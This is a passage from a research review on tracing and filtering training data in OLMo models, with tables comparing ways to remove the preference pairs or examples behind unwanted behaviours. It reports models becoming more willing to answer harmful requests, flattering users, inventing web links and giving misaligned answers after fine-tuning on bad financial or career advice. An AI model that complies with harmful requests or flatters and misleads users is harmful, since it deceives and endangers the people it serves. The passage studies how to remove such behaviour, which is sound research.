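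Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful responses by 63% on 120 prompts from real users. Scores on maths, instruction following and unnecessary refusal did not get worse. Removing the same number of pairs using rankings from a judge model or a gradient-based method worked less well, though both methods did better than this ranking at the smallest number of pairs removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient-based method.

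Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top pairs cut the behaviour by 78%. However, swapping also gives the model new examples of refusal, so the larger effect doesn't measure only the loss of the original cause. The behaviour fell by 84% when all the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses was left out, but this intervention is much less targeted.

Goodfire later applied related methods to Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. DPO on this dataset also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Ai2 (2026), which publishes the dataset, reports that Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs that reward compliance. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that changing the data or the training process fixed this problem, but only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links and to flatter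 users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

Knowing which data causes a behaviour doesn't guarantee that filtering will remove it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins in 5% of the data. For broad, diffuse traits, filtering out tokens was less reliable than other interventions, such as steering the model during training.

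### Filtering that does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got much less encouraging results. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including refusal, bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a judge model, a probe, changes in activations and influence functions. The probe's score is an alignment score because it subtracts the overall mean from a document's average activation and projects the result onto the probe's weights.

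Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was generally no better than removing the same number at random. The exception was refusal, for which the judge and the probe worked best.

Rosser and Lee had checked that the methods could work by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations, removing the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retraining the model.

| Method used to choose removals | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
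|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0% |

Filtering with influence functions removed more of the bad examples than filtering with activation changes, but left twice as much misalignment. A method can therefore find more of the bad examples and still miss those that cause the most misalignment, though part of this gap could be variation between training runs.

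Removal probably failed on ordinary behaviours because they don't depend on the training documents that display them. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce how often the model used bold. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" occurred in only about 0.2% of the documents, so removing the top 10% could have eliminated them, but the model still used them just as much.

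Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona with these behaviours earlier in training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. In support of this, starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned one. When they fine-tuned an even earlier version of the model, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

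The fine-tuned model was a weak assistant, giving usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. This makes small effects harder to measure. One apparent success, on references to ethical frameworks, came from a run in which the model had largely failed to become an assistant.

### Narrow and redundant sources

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested removal on a redundant dataset of 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no benign examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on the data and retrained it 12 times for each way of filtering the data. The full dataset produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

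A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. If 295 is roughly the minimum needed to produce misalignment, about 5,600 other examples would have to be removed before any one example became decisive. Each example's degree of responsibility, by Chockler and Halpern's measure, is then about 1/5,600.

The scores were still informative, which was clearer when Paulo and colleagues used them to choose which examples to keep rather than which to remove. Compared with training on a random 10% of examples, training on the most influential 10% raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential 10% lowered it by about 20. Scores from other models worked less well than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's data, so an example's influence depends on the model as well as the text.

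| Experiment | Source of the behaviour | Data removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri | Pairs that reward harmful compliance | 8% | Behaviour fell by 63% |
| Rosser and Lee, mixed data | One of two datasets | 50% | Best methods nearly or fully removed it |
| Paulo and colleagues | Every example | 20% | Fell from 45% to 40% |
| Rosser and Lee, ordinary behaviours | Probably many examples and earlier training | 10–25% | Mostly no better than random |

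This pattern suggests that filtering works when the behaviour has a narrow source in the data. But the two OLMo studies also differ in method. Xiao and Aranguri could compare two responses to the same prompt, which cancels out much of the subject matter, while Rosser and Lee had only one response per prompt. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, because the judge model, which read the text directly, failed too. Both studies also found that filtering can change whether a model refuses harmful requests, the one behaviour they both examined.

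The best comparison is within Rosser and Lee's study, which kept the model, data and scoring methods the same. Refusal did not increase after training only on coding or reasoning, and it was the only behaviour that filtering could reduce. Validating feelings was also weaker after that narrow training, but filtering did not reduce it, so a narrow source can't fully explain why filtering works on some behaviours and not others.

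Rosser and Lee also ran the reverse test for refusal, adding the top 25% of refusal documents to the coding-only data. Refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. Ordinary conversations might also have brought refusal back, so a comparison with the same number of random documents would show whether these particular documents were responsible.
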